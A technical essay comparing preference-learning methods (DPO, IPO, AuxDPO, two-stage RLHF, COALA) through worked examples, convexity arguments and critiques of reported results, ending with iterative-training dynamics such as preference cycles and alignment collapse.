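On a real dataset, AuxDPO gives each response its own δ and penalizes violations of the condition. If a model has more trainable parameters than the dataset has responses, the gradients are normally linearly independent. Only δ = 0 then meets the condition exactly, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues depart from the theory by enforcing the condition only loosely, within each batch, and adding a term that keeps δ away from zero. Any gains may therefore have a cause other than the one in the theory. For instance, δ might fit some votes that the policy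 would otherwise have to fit.

The gains are large. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. The model was trained either on pairs of right and wrong answers from the same test or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. DPOP is a variant of DPO that penalizes lowering the probability of preferred responses.

| Method | Trained on MMLU-Pro pairs | Trained on UltraFeedback |
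|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 31.7% |
| DPOP | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

Gopalan and colleagues also measured how often three models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, gave the better response in a pair a higher probability. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, test and training data, though IPO beat AuxDPO in at least one. AuxDPO clearly beat DPO when only the last block or a small adapter was trainable, where the theory predicts the most misspecification. The experiments leave out two-stage RLHF, the method AuxDPO is meant to imitate, so they don't show how much of the gap between DPO and RLHF it closes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, AuxDPO reserved about three times as much GPU memory as DPO.

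### When the reward model may be too small as well

In two-stage training, the reward model can also be too small. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare two-stage training with DPO when the reward class, the policy class or both are too small. They judge a policy by its value, which is its average true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. They first assume exact optimization at every stage and unlimited comparisons between responses from the reference policy.

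Under these assumptions, two-stage training returns the best policy in the class for its learned reward, and DPO returns the best one for its implied reward. The method that performs better is the one whose reward leads to the better policy.

| Class that is too small | Which method wins | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Tie | Both methods find the optimal policy. |
| Policy class only | Two-stage training | It learns the true reward, then finds the best policy in the class. Online DPO doesn't always close the gap. |
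| Reward class only | DPO | The policy class still implies the true reward. |
| Both, when they represent the same rewards | Two-stage training and DPO tie, but online DPO can beat both | The first two fit the same reward to the same data. Online DPO collects different data. |
| Both, when one represents more rewards than the other | Either can win | Neither reward is right, and the one that fits the votes better may not give the better policy. |

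A small example explains most of the table. Responses A and B have a true reward of 1 and C has a true reward of 0, but C's features lie halfway between A's and B's, so a linear reward must give C the average of the rewards for A and B. Votes for A over C favor a higher reward for A than for B, and votes for B over C favor the reverse equally strongly, so the best linear fit gives all three the same reward.

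Let β = 0.1 and let the reference policy give each response probability 1/3. If the policy is log-linear in these features, DPO leaves it at the reference, with a value of 0.67. Two-stage training with an unrestricted reward model learns the true rewards and moves nearly all the probability to either A or B, for a value of 0.89. If instead the reward model is linear and the policy is unrestricted, two-stage training learns a constant reward and stays at 0.67, while DPO reaches the overall optimum of 0.96 by dividing almost all the probability between A and B.

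When the reward and policy classes are both too small, a reward model that fits the votes less well can lead to a higher value. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model can express only a slight preference for A over B, with C in between. This fits the votes less well than a constant reward, but it moves some probability away from C and raises the value to 0.73. The paper also constructs a case in which a larger reward class makes two-stage training do worse than DPO, by about 0.000005 in value. This case rules out a general theorem, but the difference is far too small to matter to a developer.

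Online DPO gains its advantage by changing which pairs annotators compare. Consider an example with the same features, where the true rewards are 24 for A, 12 for B and 0 for C, β = 1, and the log of the ratio between A's and B's probabilities is at most 4. People almost always prefer B to C, but the policy can fit that preference only by also ranking B above A. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, DPO and two-stage training with the same linear rewards both give A a probability of 59%, for an average true reward of 15.8. With online DPO, comparisons between B and C become rare as A becomes more common, and the policy reaches its limit of 87% for A, for an average true reward of 21.0.

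Fresh samples don't help when A and B are equally good. With true rewards of 12, 12 and 0, A and B stay equally common, and the effects of their comparisons with C still cancel. Online DPO therefore stays at the reference, where the average true reward is 8, while two-stage training with the correct reward reaches 10.6. Shi and colleagues confirmed the failure numerically for a sampling scheme designed to make online DPO follow the gradient of the value. That design works only if the implied reward is already close to the true one, and a policy class that is too small may prevent this.

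They argue that, at equal size, a policy is more likely than a reward model to be too small. A reward model only has to score finished responses. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it has to reflect how the rest of the response may turn out. For each candidate token, the optimal policy depends on

β log( average of exp(r* / β) over continuations drawn from π_ref )

This mixes the true reward with the reference policy's habits and can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

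### The cost in comparisons

The same difference can make DPO need more data, even if both classes are large enough. Shi and colleagues analyse responses of two tokens. The first token has d features, but only k of them affect its reward. A reward model can exploit this by penalizing the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which pushes most of them to zero. DPO's weights for the first token must also account for the value of the second token that is likely to follow, and this can involve all d features. With n comparisons, the mean squared error in the reward gaps is

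- at most of order √(k log d / n) for the reward model
- at least of order d / n for DPO

The separation holds only for moderate amounts of data, because d / n shrinks faster than the square root. With d = 4,096 and k = 10, and ignoring constants, d / n is 0.20 and the square root is 0.06 at 20,000 comparisons, and they meet at about 200,000. The corresponding bounds for the value of the trained policy meet at about 15,000. Beyond these points the theorem shows no advantage for the reward model. The proof also fixes the weights for the second token at their true values. A modified DPO that computed the reference policy's contribution in advance could in principle exploit the same sparsity.

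Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. To restrict the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. To restrict the policy, they froze the first half of its blocks. Over three runs per condition, two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was restricted, and lost when only the reward model was restricted or when both were. These results match the theory, but when the reward model was unrestricted, they used the true reward instead of a learned one, so the win for two-stage training shows how it performs with a perfect reward model.

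In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward when data was scarce. Shi and colleagues suggest that DPO beat proximal policy optimization in the original DPO paper because the reward model in that experiment was weak.

### Bounds for linear rewards and log-linear policies

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, give explicit rates for a reward that is linear in d_R features and a policy that is log-linear in d_P features. They measure how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible, without subtracting the KL penalty. Leaving out factors for coverage, the shortfall is at most the sum of these terms:

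| Source of error | Two-stage training | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β · KL(π_best ‖ π_ref) | β · KL(π_best ‖ π_ref) |
| Limited comparisons | √(d_R / n) | d_P / (βn) |
| True reward not linear in the reward features | 2ε | the smaller of 2ε and a multiple of β · KL(π_θ* ‖ π*) |

The policy π_best has the highest true reward, π* is the best policy under the KL penalty, and π_θ* is the best log-linear policy under the same penalty. The number ε is the largest error of the best linear reward on any response.

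For a fixed β, DPO's second term falls faster with n than the term for two-stage training. But the error from the KL penalty remains, and lowering β to reduce it makes the second term larger. The best compromise is a β of order √(d_P / n), which gives an error of the same order. Both methods then improve at the same rate as n grows, and which one has the smaller error depends on the number of features each uses. With 100 reward features, 10,000 policy features and a million comparisons, the errors are of order 0.01 for two-stage training and 0.1 for DPO.

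More comparisons don't reduce the 2ε in the last row. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO can avoid this error by lowering β as n grows, provided that the KL divergence in the last row stays bounded. But it doesn't stay bounded if the class contains no good policy. By the formula that gave the optimal RLHF policy, β · KL(π_θ* ‖ π*) equals the difference in value between the best policy overall and the best log-linear one, which in that case doesn't vanish as β approaches zero. In the earlier example where the middle of three responses was best, no log-linear policy has a true reward above 1.15, while the best possible is 2, so the term approaches 0.85.

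The theorem assumes that the optimal policy is log-linear, so the policy's features can express the true reward even though the reward model's features cannot. Shi and colleagues also find that DPO does better in this case. Nika and colleagues' result therefore gives no reason to expect DPO to work well when the policy class is too small.

### What depends on exact optimization

All three papers find that DPO and two-stage training aim at the same policy when both classes are large enough. If only the policy class is too small, Gopalan and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both favor two-stage training. A larger policy class reduces DPO's disadvantage, but the bounds of Shi and colleagues and of Nika and colleagues imply that DPO then needs more comparisons. None of the papers measures how far the true reward lies from the set of rewards that a fully trained language model implies, so we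 don't know how large the effect is in practice.

Nika and colleagues show that their rates still hold under approximate optimization when the reward is linear and the optimal policy is log-linear. Gradient descent reduces the optimization error by a constant factor about every n steps for the reward model and every n/β steps for DPO. Their result for a misspecified reward assumes exact optimization, as do the order reversal and every row of Shi and colleagues' table of cases.

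This assumption makes little difference to the order reversal. The DPO loss is convex in that example, so an ordinary solver finds the bad optimum. Gradient descent from the reference policy moves in the wrong direction from the first step, so stopping early reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

The advantage of two-stage training depends much more on exact optimization. When A and B both have a reward of 1 and C has 0, shifting the policy towards A has the same effect on its value as shifting it towards B, so the slope at the reference policy is zero. At β = 0.1, a gradient method that starts there improves the policy only if random noise first moves it towards A or B. If β is above 1/3, the reference policy is a local optimum, so a small random move isn't enough.

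## COALA: a convex network on top of a frozen language model

One way to make exact optimization possible is to freeze the language model and fit only a small scoring network on its features. Feng and Pilanci (2026) do this with a method called COALA in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*. The scoring network has two layers, so it can represent far more rewards than a weighted sum of the features, yet fitting it is a convex problem. COALA matched or beat DPO in most of their tests with a fraction of the training compute. However, their convexity proof doesn't cover pairs of responses with different features, and they didn't test for overoptimization.

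### How a two-layer network becomes a convex program

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. A two-layer ReLU network computes

f(x) = Σ_j α_j max(0, u_j · x)

Each term is a neuron with input weights u_j and an output weight α_j. Such a network can represent the true rewards in the earlier example, where three responses had features 0, 1 and 2 and rewards 0, 2 and 1. If every response also has a constant feature, 2 max(0, x) − 3 max(0, x − 1) gives exactly these rewards.

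Training the network directly is non-convex because of the kink in the ReLU and the product of α_j and u_j. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) remove both obstacles in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*.

They deal with the kink by listing activation patterns. On a fixed training set, each neuron is on for some examples and off for the others. While this pattern stays the same, the neuron's output on each example is either u · x or 0, so it is linear in u. In the three-response example, only six of the eight patterns are possible. Because u · x is a straight line in the feature, no neuron can be on for the low and high responses but off for the middle one, or the reverse.

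The product disappears because of the usual penalty on large weights, (λ/2)(‖u‖² + α²) for each neuron. Doubling u and halving α doesn't change the output, so the best network has ‖u‖ = |α|. The penalty is then λ‖αu‖, which depends only on the product. A single vector can therefore replace the pair, either v = αu if α is positive or w = −αu if it is negative.

The new problem has one v_i and one w_i for each pattern i, and minimizes

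loss + λ Σ_i (‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖)

The output on example x is the sum of (v_i − w_i) · x over the patterns that are on at x. Each v_i and w_i must produce pattern i, so its dot product with x can't be negative where the pattern is on or positive where it is off. The outputs and constraints are linear in v_i and w_i, so the problem is convex for any convex loss.

For a single example with x = 1, a target of 1 and λ = 0.1, gradient descent on the original problem can get stuck at u = α = 0. The convex version minimizes ½(v − 1)² + 0.1v, which is lowest at v = 0.9. The corresponding neuron has u and α both equal to about 0.95.

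Pilanci and Ergen prove that the two problems have the same lowest value if the network has enough neurons, and that n + 1 neurons are always enough for n examples. The optimum need not be unique. For instance, one neuron can replace two that point in the same direction without changing the value.

### Sampled patterns

For n examples whose features have rank r, the number of patterns is at most

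2r (e(n − 1) / r)^r

Examples that lie in the same direction switch on and off together, which reduces the number of patterns. Zeger and Pilanci's *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning* gives the example of the points (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0), which allow only three patterns besides the one with everything off. But the number is usually enormous. With 4,096 features and 54,825 examples, the number of training pairs in one of COALA's datasets, the bound has more than 6,000 digits.

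Developers therefore sample patterns by drawing random vectors u and recording which examples each one switches on, until they have as many patterns as their computing budget allows. The problem is still convex, but its solution is only the best among networks that use the sampled patterns.

The loss from sampling patterns is known only for idealized data. Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, assume that the features are independent draws from a normal distribution and that the number of examples, n, is proportional to the number of features. Under these assumptions, with enough sampled patterns, the minimum of the sampled problem is with high probability at most C√(log 2n) times the true minimum, for some constant C ≥ 1. For 54,825 examples, this factor is at least 3.4. Feng and Pilanci cite the result as proof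 that the difference is negligible, but the theorem does not establish that, and a language model's features are not independent normal draws.

Sampling can work much better than the bound suggests. In an experiment by Kim and Pilanci with 300 examples and 10 features, the full problem would have had about 30¹⁰ variables, but about 30 neurons were enough for a low loss. Zeger and Pilanci cite a guarantee of reaching the exact optimum, but it requires more random draws than there are patterns. They also note that solutions of the sampled problem correspond to stationary points of the original one, where gradient descent could stop. The random choice of patterns thus plays a similar role to the random starting weights in ordinary training.

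### Two phases of training

COALA runs each text through a frozen language model and records the last hidden layer, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. In the first phase, it fits both layers of the scoring network, or head, to labels of +1 and −1 by solving the sampled convex problem with a squared loss.

COALA uses the CRONOS solver (Feng, Frangella and Pilanci, 2024), which keeps two copies of the weights. In each round, it fits one copy to the labels, shrinks the other towards zero under the penalty while satisfying the constraints, and then applies a correction that pulls the copies together. After K rounds, the excess loss over the minimum of the sampled problem and the difference between the copies are both guaranteed to be of order 1/K.

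In an earlier test of CRONOS, Feng and colleagues used features from GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With the original features, CRONOS reached 77.7% accuracy, while a linear layer trained with AdamW, a standard optimizer, reached between 40.3% and 73.7%, depending on the learning rate. After they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the reviews for one epoch, CRONOS reached 93.9% and the best AdamW run reached 93.7%. The convex head avoided the search for a learning rate, but fine-tuning the features raised accuracy far more than replacing the best AdamW head with CRONOS did. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from extra data, because CRONOS saw only two batches of reviews in the first test.

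COALA's second phase freezes the first layer and refits only the output weights θ. Let h(x) be the list of outputs from the first layer. For a label y of +1 or −1, the loss is

log(1 + exp(m − βy θ · h(x)))

where β sets the scale and m > 0 is an offset that favors a wider gap. This is logistic regression, so the second phase fits a linear reward to features that the first phase learned from the same data.

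Each phase can approach its own optimum, but the finished head may not be optimal for either loss, because the first layer is fitted to the squared loss and the second is fitted to the logistic loss given the first.

### The convexity proof

Feng and Pilanci derive the second-phase loss from the DPO loss by dropping the reference policy and adding the offset:

−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)) − m )

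Here π is computed from the head's score g(x) = θ · h(x), as π(y | x) = σ(y g(x)), and is not the language model's probability of a text. In the appendix, Feng and Pilanci replace π(y_l | x) with 1 − π(y_w | x), which is correct if winning and losing are two labels for the same input. The log-ratio is then log σ(g) − log σ(−g) = g, which is linear in θ, so the loss is convex.

A preference pair, however, contains two responses with different features. They have separate scores, g_w and g_l, and their probabilities needn't add up to 1. The log-ratio is log σ(g_w) − log σ(g_l), which is not linear in θ.

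Convexity can fail even with one weight. Let β = 1 and m = 0, and let h be 0 for the winner and 1 for the loser. The loss simplifies to log(1 + 2σ(θ)), which is 0.04 at θ = −4, 0.69 at θ = 0 and 1.09 at θ = 4. The average of the two outer values is 0.56, which is below the loss at the midpoint.

The pipeline on Feng and Pilanci's project page, *COALA* (2026), extracts features for both the chosen and rejected responses. Two ways of using these features keep the loss convex.

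The first is to treat every response as a separate example, labeled +1 if it was chosen and −1 if it was rejected. This fits the paper's description of the head as a binary classifier, and the proof then holds. But the head no longer follows the Bradley-Terry model, because it classifies each response without reference to its rival. Suppose a response of quality 5 beats one of quality 4 on one prompt, and a response of quality 1 beats one of quality 0 on another. Higher quality wins both comparisons, but as separate examples the labels conflict, since 1 counts as good and 4 as bad. Logistic regression with an intercept then gives quality a weight of only 0.24.

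The second way is to use the score itself as the reward, with the loss −log σ(g_w − g_l − m). This loss is convex in θ, and minimizing it is the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit on the features h, apart from the offset m. A developer could also use the convex reformulation to fit both layers with this loss in one problem, because the reformulation works for any convex loss on the network's outputs.

A single penalized problem would also ensure that a finite minimizer exists. The second-phase loss has no penalty on θ, so it has no finite minimizer when the data is separable. Feng and Pilanci prove that accelerated gradient descent brings the loss within order 1/k² of its minimum after k steps, though in practice they run AdamW. The standard version of that bound assumes that a minimizer exists, because its constant depends on the distance to one.

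### From a score to a text

The head only produces scores, and COALA never changes the language model's weights. To write an answer, it uses the head to guide the frozen model's choice of tokens:

1. The model proposes likely next tokens. The pool contains at most the 50 most probable ones, cut off where they account for 90% of the probability, and COALA takes five candidates from it.
2. COALA adds each candidate to the text so far, and the head scores the result from the model's last hidden layer.
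3. It rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and uses them to adjust the candidates' probabilities.
4. It samples one token from the adjusted probabilities and continues. The head intervenes only at every fifth token.

Because of the rescaling, multiplying θ by 10 would leave the text unchanged. Only the direction of the weights matters, so weights that grow without limit do no harm by their size alone. But the rescaling also puts candidates with nearly identical scores a full unit apart, so a meaningless difference can affect the text as strongly as a real one.

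The head also has to score unfinished responses, although it was trained on finished ones. As Shi and colleagues found for token-by-token policies, the best next token depends on how the rest of the response is likely to turn out. COALA doesn't train the head to predict this.

### Results against DPO

Feng and Pilanci tested COALA on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The win rates below are for Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval2, where a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. They are adjusted for answer length and shown with the standard deviation over three runs. Like COALA, ORPO is a preference method that needs no reference policy. The starting model was fine-tuned only on example answers.

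| Training data | COALA | DPO | ORPO | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EduFeedback | 40.90 ± 0.09 | 40.68 ± 0.10 | 23.87 ± 0.60 | 10.92 ± 0.20 |
| IMDb | 27.64 ± 0.27 | 21.79 ± 0.29 | 12.10 ± 0.71 | 8.16 ± 0.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 20.64 ± 0.08 | 18.89 ± 0.31 | 12.91 ± 0.50 | 7.41 ± 0.30 |

COALA beat DPO by 0.2 to 6.1 points in all nine combinations of model and dataset, including those with two other 7-billion-parameter models. The EduFeedback result for Llama is best read as a tie, because DPO scored slightly higher without the length adjustment (38.53 against 38.20).

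The standard deviations probably understate the uncertainty. According to an appendix, Feng and Pilanci averaged the scores over twenty questions per judge. If this includes AlpacaEval2, a win rate of 40% has a standard error of about 11 points from the choice of questions alone. Asking every method the same questions would cancel part of this error when comparing them.

The size of the gain over the starting model also depends on the test. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of 10, COALA with Llama scored 8.0 on EduFeedback, compared with 7.9 for the starting model. With Mistral-7B on the same data, COALA scored 6.9, compared with 8.1 for the starting model. Repeating the guided sampling with the head switched off or with random weights could show how much of the AlpacaEval2 gain comes from the learned preferences, but Feng and Pilanci report neither control.

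The head's weak accuracy on general preferences makes such a control more important. After the first phase, the Llama head classified 90.4% of examples correctly on IMDb, 71.0% on EduFeedback and 57.7% on UltraFeedback, where chance is about 50%. Training the first phase with AdamW instead of CRONOS, the convex solver, lowered accuracy to 86.6%, 68.6% and 51.2%, respectively.

EduFeedback's labels also capture something narrower than preference. GPT-4o wrote the dataset's 26,621 student-tutor conversations, and no one compared the answers. Feng and Pilanci treat the tutor's immediate reply as chosen and the next one in the same conversation as rejected. In one example, the chosen reply compares Baroque and Romantic music, while the rejected one explains who led orchestras in the Classical period. A head could learn to tell such replies apart by topic alone. Feng and Pilanci describe this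 labeling rule as a heuristic for directness and use it only for this dataset.

### Computing costs

For Llama-3.1-8B on EduFeedback, Feng and Pilanci list 1,805 trillion operations for COALA, which is 17.6% of the 10,253 trillion they list for DPO. COALA ran on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and DPO ran on a data-center card with 40 GB.

The totals are too small for a full pass through the dataset if they are in the usual units. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations to process one token, so 1,805 trillion operations would be enough for about 113,000 tokens. That is less than one token for each of the 118,090 responses in the training pairs. The ratio is meaningful only if the measurements covered the same share of the work for both methods. A large saving is still plausible, since COALA doesn't compute gradients through the language model.

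COALA's advantage shrinks once fine-tuning and text generation are counted. Both methods usually start from a fine-tuned model, and the paper lists 2,851 trillion operations for the fine-tuning. Including these operations for both methods raises COALA's training compute from 17.6% to about 36% of DPO's. COALA also needs more compute every time it writes an answer, because scoring five candidates at every fifth token nearly doubles the number of tokens that the language model has to process. A model trained with DPO generates text without this extra computation.

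### The human study

Feng and Pilanci also asked 107 volunteers, 50 from a deep learning class and 57 from the technology sector, to choose the best of four answers without knowing which method had produced each. There were 25 questions for each dataset. The best answer meant the most helpful one for EduFeedback and the most positive film review for IMDb. The table gives each method's share of the choices, with 95% confidence intervals.

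| Dataset | COALA | DPO | ORPO | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EduFeedback | 39.1% ± 9.2 | 28.8% ± 8.6 | 15.5% ± 6.8 | 16.6% ± 7.1 |
| IMDb | 42.7% ± 9.4 | 24.8% ± 8.2 | 20.1% ± 7.6 | 12.4% ± 6.2 |

COALA clearly beat ORPO and the starting model on both datasets. Its interval overlaps with DPO's on EduFeedback but not on IMDb.

The intervals treat the study as 107 independent choices, which leaves out the large variation between questions. COALA's answer to "What is a sonata?" won 65% of the votes to DPO's 30%, but DPO's answer about the most valuable work of art won by 39% to 31%. Each method had only one answer per question, so one unusually good or bad sample could decide the result for all 107 people. COALA also did better on the seven EduFeedback questions printed in the appendix, where it averaged 54%, than on the other 18, where its overall share implies an average of about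 33%.

### The expressiveness tradeoff

Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that a global optimum for the head isn't one for the whole system. They expect freezing the language model to do more harm when its features lack the information needed to tell the responses apart, as may happen with subtle differences in creative writing. They expect the same when the task requires a fundamental change in how the model writes, not just in its style or choice of facts. They consider the tradeoff favorable for their intended uses, such as concise instructions and tutoring, where a small organization may value low cost and keeping its data on its own machines.

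The first problem may explain the 57.7% accuracy on UltraFeedback, but so could noisy labels or treating each response separately. A larger head would not help if the features lack the necessary information. The second problem arises partly because, during sampling, the head can only select from tokens to which the frozen model already assigns high probability, so COALA can't make the model produce an answer it would never have begun.

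### Rising margins and overoptimization

Feng and Pilanci tracked the reward margin during training, the average gap between the learned rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. COALA's margins rose steadily, while DPO's were noisy and often leveled off or fell. This is evidence that COALA's optimization is stable, at least at the settings they tried.

The margin measures how well COALA fits the recorded pairs, not the quality of the text it writes. A rising margin is not evidence against reward hacking, because the learned reward also rises during reward hacking. The margin can also increase just because the weights get larger, which has no effect on the text.

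Convexity also doesn't guarantee that the margin will rise during training. In the earlier example, A wins nine votes out of ten. If training starts with a reward gap of 10 in A's favor, the average margin is 8 and the log loss is 1.0. At the optimum, the gap is 2.2, the margin is 1.8 and the loss is 0.33, so a perfect solver would lower the margin while improving the predictions.

Feng and Pilanci did not test for overoptimization. A test like those with gold reward models would gradually increase the head's influence on the choice of tokens, or give it more candidates, and check whether an independent measure of quality eventually falls. The human study tested only one strength, at which people preferred COALA's answers to the starting model's. With only five candidates at every fifth token, this may have been mild optimization, and the study doesn't show what would happen if it were stronger.

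## Training in rounds: whether a unique optimum each time gives stability

COALA's steady margins come from one fit to a fixed set of responses. Developers often work in rounds instead, training a policy, collecting preferences between its responses, and training again. A convex fit makes the result of each round reproducible, but the policy can still cycle or concentrate on a single response, because each fit changes the data for the next.

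### Retraining on data that the last fit changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of loop for any model whose use affects the data it later learns from. A one-parameter example in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows how the loop can fail to converge. In its simplest version, the loss is θ²/2 − zθ, which is strongly convex and has its only minimum at θ = z. Using the model moves the data to z = 1 + εθ, so the next fit is 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.5, successive fits of 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 approach 2. With ε = 1.5, the fits are 0, 1, 2.5 and 4.75, and they grow without limit.

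Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single point if

ε · b < γ

where γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, b limits how fast its gradient changes with the data, and ε limits how far the data move per unit of change in the parameters. They also show that convexity without a positive γ isn't enough. A ridge penalty raises γ and so makes convergence easier, but it does this by pulling the weights towards zero.

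### One round, one optimum

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, apply the same question to IPO and DPO. They consider one prompt, unlimited votes and a policy that can take any form. The two responses in each comparison are independent draws from a sampling distribution μ. The win rate of response i is its chance of beating a draw from μ:

w_i = Σ_j μ_j P(i preferred to j)

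If μ gives every response positive probability, IPO has exactly one optimal policy, proportional to π_ref(i) · exp(w_i / β). DPO's optimum is also unique. Its implicit rewards r are the ones that reproduce the win rates:

Σ_j μ_j σ(r_i − r_j) = w_i for every i

Both losses are convex in the log-ratios but not in the probabilities. DPO also needs a condition missing from Chen and colleagues' theorem, that no group of responses wins every vote against the rest. If μ omits some responses, neither optimum is unique.

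The unique optimum usually moves when the sampling distribution μ changes. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is the same for every μ only if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, while IPO's can change even then. Suppose that A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. Under uniform sampling, the win rates against a random draw are 53% for A, 63% for B and 33% for C, so IPO favors B even though A beats both B and C. DPO ranks the responses in the same order, because the left side of its equation increases with r_i. If 90% of draws are A and the rest are split equally between B and C, the win rates become 51%, 48% and 43%, and both methods favor A.

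No fixed μ avoids this problem for all preferences. If a response beats every rival, some μ ranks it first, but the μ in Chen and colleagues' proof puts most of its probability on that response, so a developer would need to know the winner already to choose it.

New rounds can supply this information. With IPO, β = 0.1 and a fixed uniform reference, the first round gives A only 26% and B 71%. Most of the next comparisons involve B, which A beats, so the second round gives A 58%. The policy then settles near 54% for A and 41% for B.

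### A cycle over seventeen rounds

Chen and colleagues describe a sequence of rounds with two settings. The first, ρ, is how closely the reference follows the policy. At ρ = 0 the reference stays fixed, and at ρ = 1 each new policy becomes the next reference, which *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes as typical of DPO in rounds. The second, s, is the share of compared responses drawn from the current policy, with the rest drawn from a fixed distribution. For IPO the update is

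π_new(i) ∝ π(i)^ρ · π_ref(i)^(1 − ρ) · exp(w_i / β)

In the earlier cycle, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time. The table gives the shares of A, B and C when β = 0.4, s = 1 and the starting policy slightly favors A.

| Round | Reference replaced each round | Reference fixed at equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40%, 30%, 30% | 40%, 30%, 30% |
| 1 | 40%, 27%, 33% | 33%, 30%, 37% |
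| 4 | 28%, 27%, 45% | 34%, 33%, 33% |
| 8 | 22%, 54%, 24% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 13 | 67%, 12%, 21% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 17 | 12%, 8%, 80% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

When A is common, C wins most of its votes and becomes more common. This favors B, which beats C, and then A, which beats B. Replacing the reference preserves the gains from earlier rounds, so each swing overshoots further than the last. This happens even though every fit in the table is the exact, unique optimum for its round.

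Let m be the margin by which each preference in the cycle exceeds 50%, here 0.4. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy close to equal shares moves away from them and oscillates if

ρ² + s²m² / (3β²) > 1

With ρ = 1, this holds for any β if s is positive. With a fixed reference and s = 1, it holds in this example only when β is below 0.23. For DPO the second term is 16 times as large, which raises the threshold to 0.92. The term is larger because the logistic function has a slope of only 1/4 at zero, so the reward gap under DPO must be four times the difference in win rates to reproduce it. So at β = 0.4 with a fixed reference, IPO settles but DPO does not.

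They also prove that IPO converges from any starting point if ρ + sN/(2β) < 1, where N measures the overall size of the margins, and that N is at most (K − 1)/2 for K responses. With 1,001 responses, a fixed reference and s = 1, this bound guarantees convergence only for β above 250. Another way of measuring distance gives a far weaker requirement. If the log-ratios between responses change by at most D, differences between win rates change by at most D/2, so ρ + s/(2β) < 1 is enough for any number of responses. With a fixed reference, IPO therefore always converges when β is above 0.5. However, no response can then gain more than a factor of about 7 over another, relative to the reference.

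### Consistent preferences and a vanishing penalty

Without cycles, the policy may instead concentrate on one response. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO recovers the true rewards in every round. With a fixed reference, the second round returns the same policy as the first. But if each policy becomes the next reference, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so ten rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. For ρ below 1, the policy converges to the one that a single round with a penalty of (1 − ρ)β would give.

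Chen and colleagues prove similar results for a wider class of consistent preferences, which they call strongly transitive. At ρ = 1, the share of the best response approaches 100%. This doesn't require fresh samples, because the reference alone preserves the gains from earlier rounds.

Concentrating on the best response reduces variety but may otherwise be harmless if the votes are right. If the learned reward is wrong, however, the developer is optimizing it harder than a single round at the same β would. In the word-count example, five rounds at β = 10 with the same fitted reward end at the same policy as one round at β = 2, and that policy did worse than the reference.

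To test their theory, Chen and colleagues derived preference probabilities from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. For each pair of responses, they picked one quality at random and applied the logistic function to the difference in scores. Of 7,497 sets of four responses, 4,924 were strongly transitive and only 118 contained cycles, even though choosing a quality at random for each pair helps to create cycles. On average, both oscillation and concentration increased as the reference followed the policy more closely or the penalty weakened. These simulations apply the update formula to four probabilities and don't train a language model.

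### How a policy shifts the next reward model

With a separate reward model, the loop runs through its weights. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, calculate this effect by assuming that the reward loss is strongly convex. Let L(θ, w) be the loss of reward weights w on responses from a policy with parameters θ, and let w*(θ) be the weights that minimize it. The gradient of L with respect to w is zero at w*(θ). Differentiating this condition with respect to θ gives

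dw*/dθ = −H⁻¹ ∇²_wθ L

where H is the Hessian with respect to w. Strong convexity guarantees that there is only one w* and that H has an inverse.

The same calculation works for a single response. If the policy produces y slightly more often, the refitted weights move in the direction −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y), where ℓ(y) is the loss on y. A policy that took the refit into account would therefore maximize, apart from the KL penalty, the average of

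r(y) − g · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y)

where g is the average gradient of the reward with respect to w over the policy's responses. The second term is the effect of y on the average reward that the policy will earn after the refit. Ordinary RLHF leaves it out and treats the reward model as fixed.

Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. By the time new data corrects those scores, the policy has moved on to other overrated responses.

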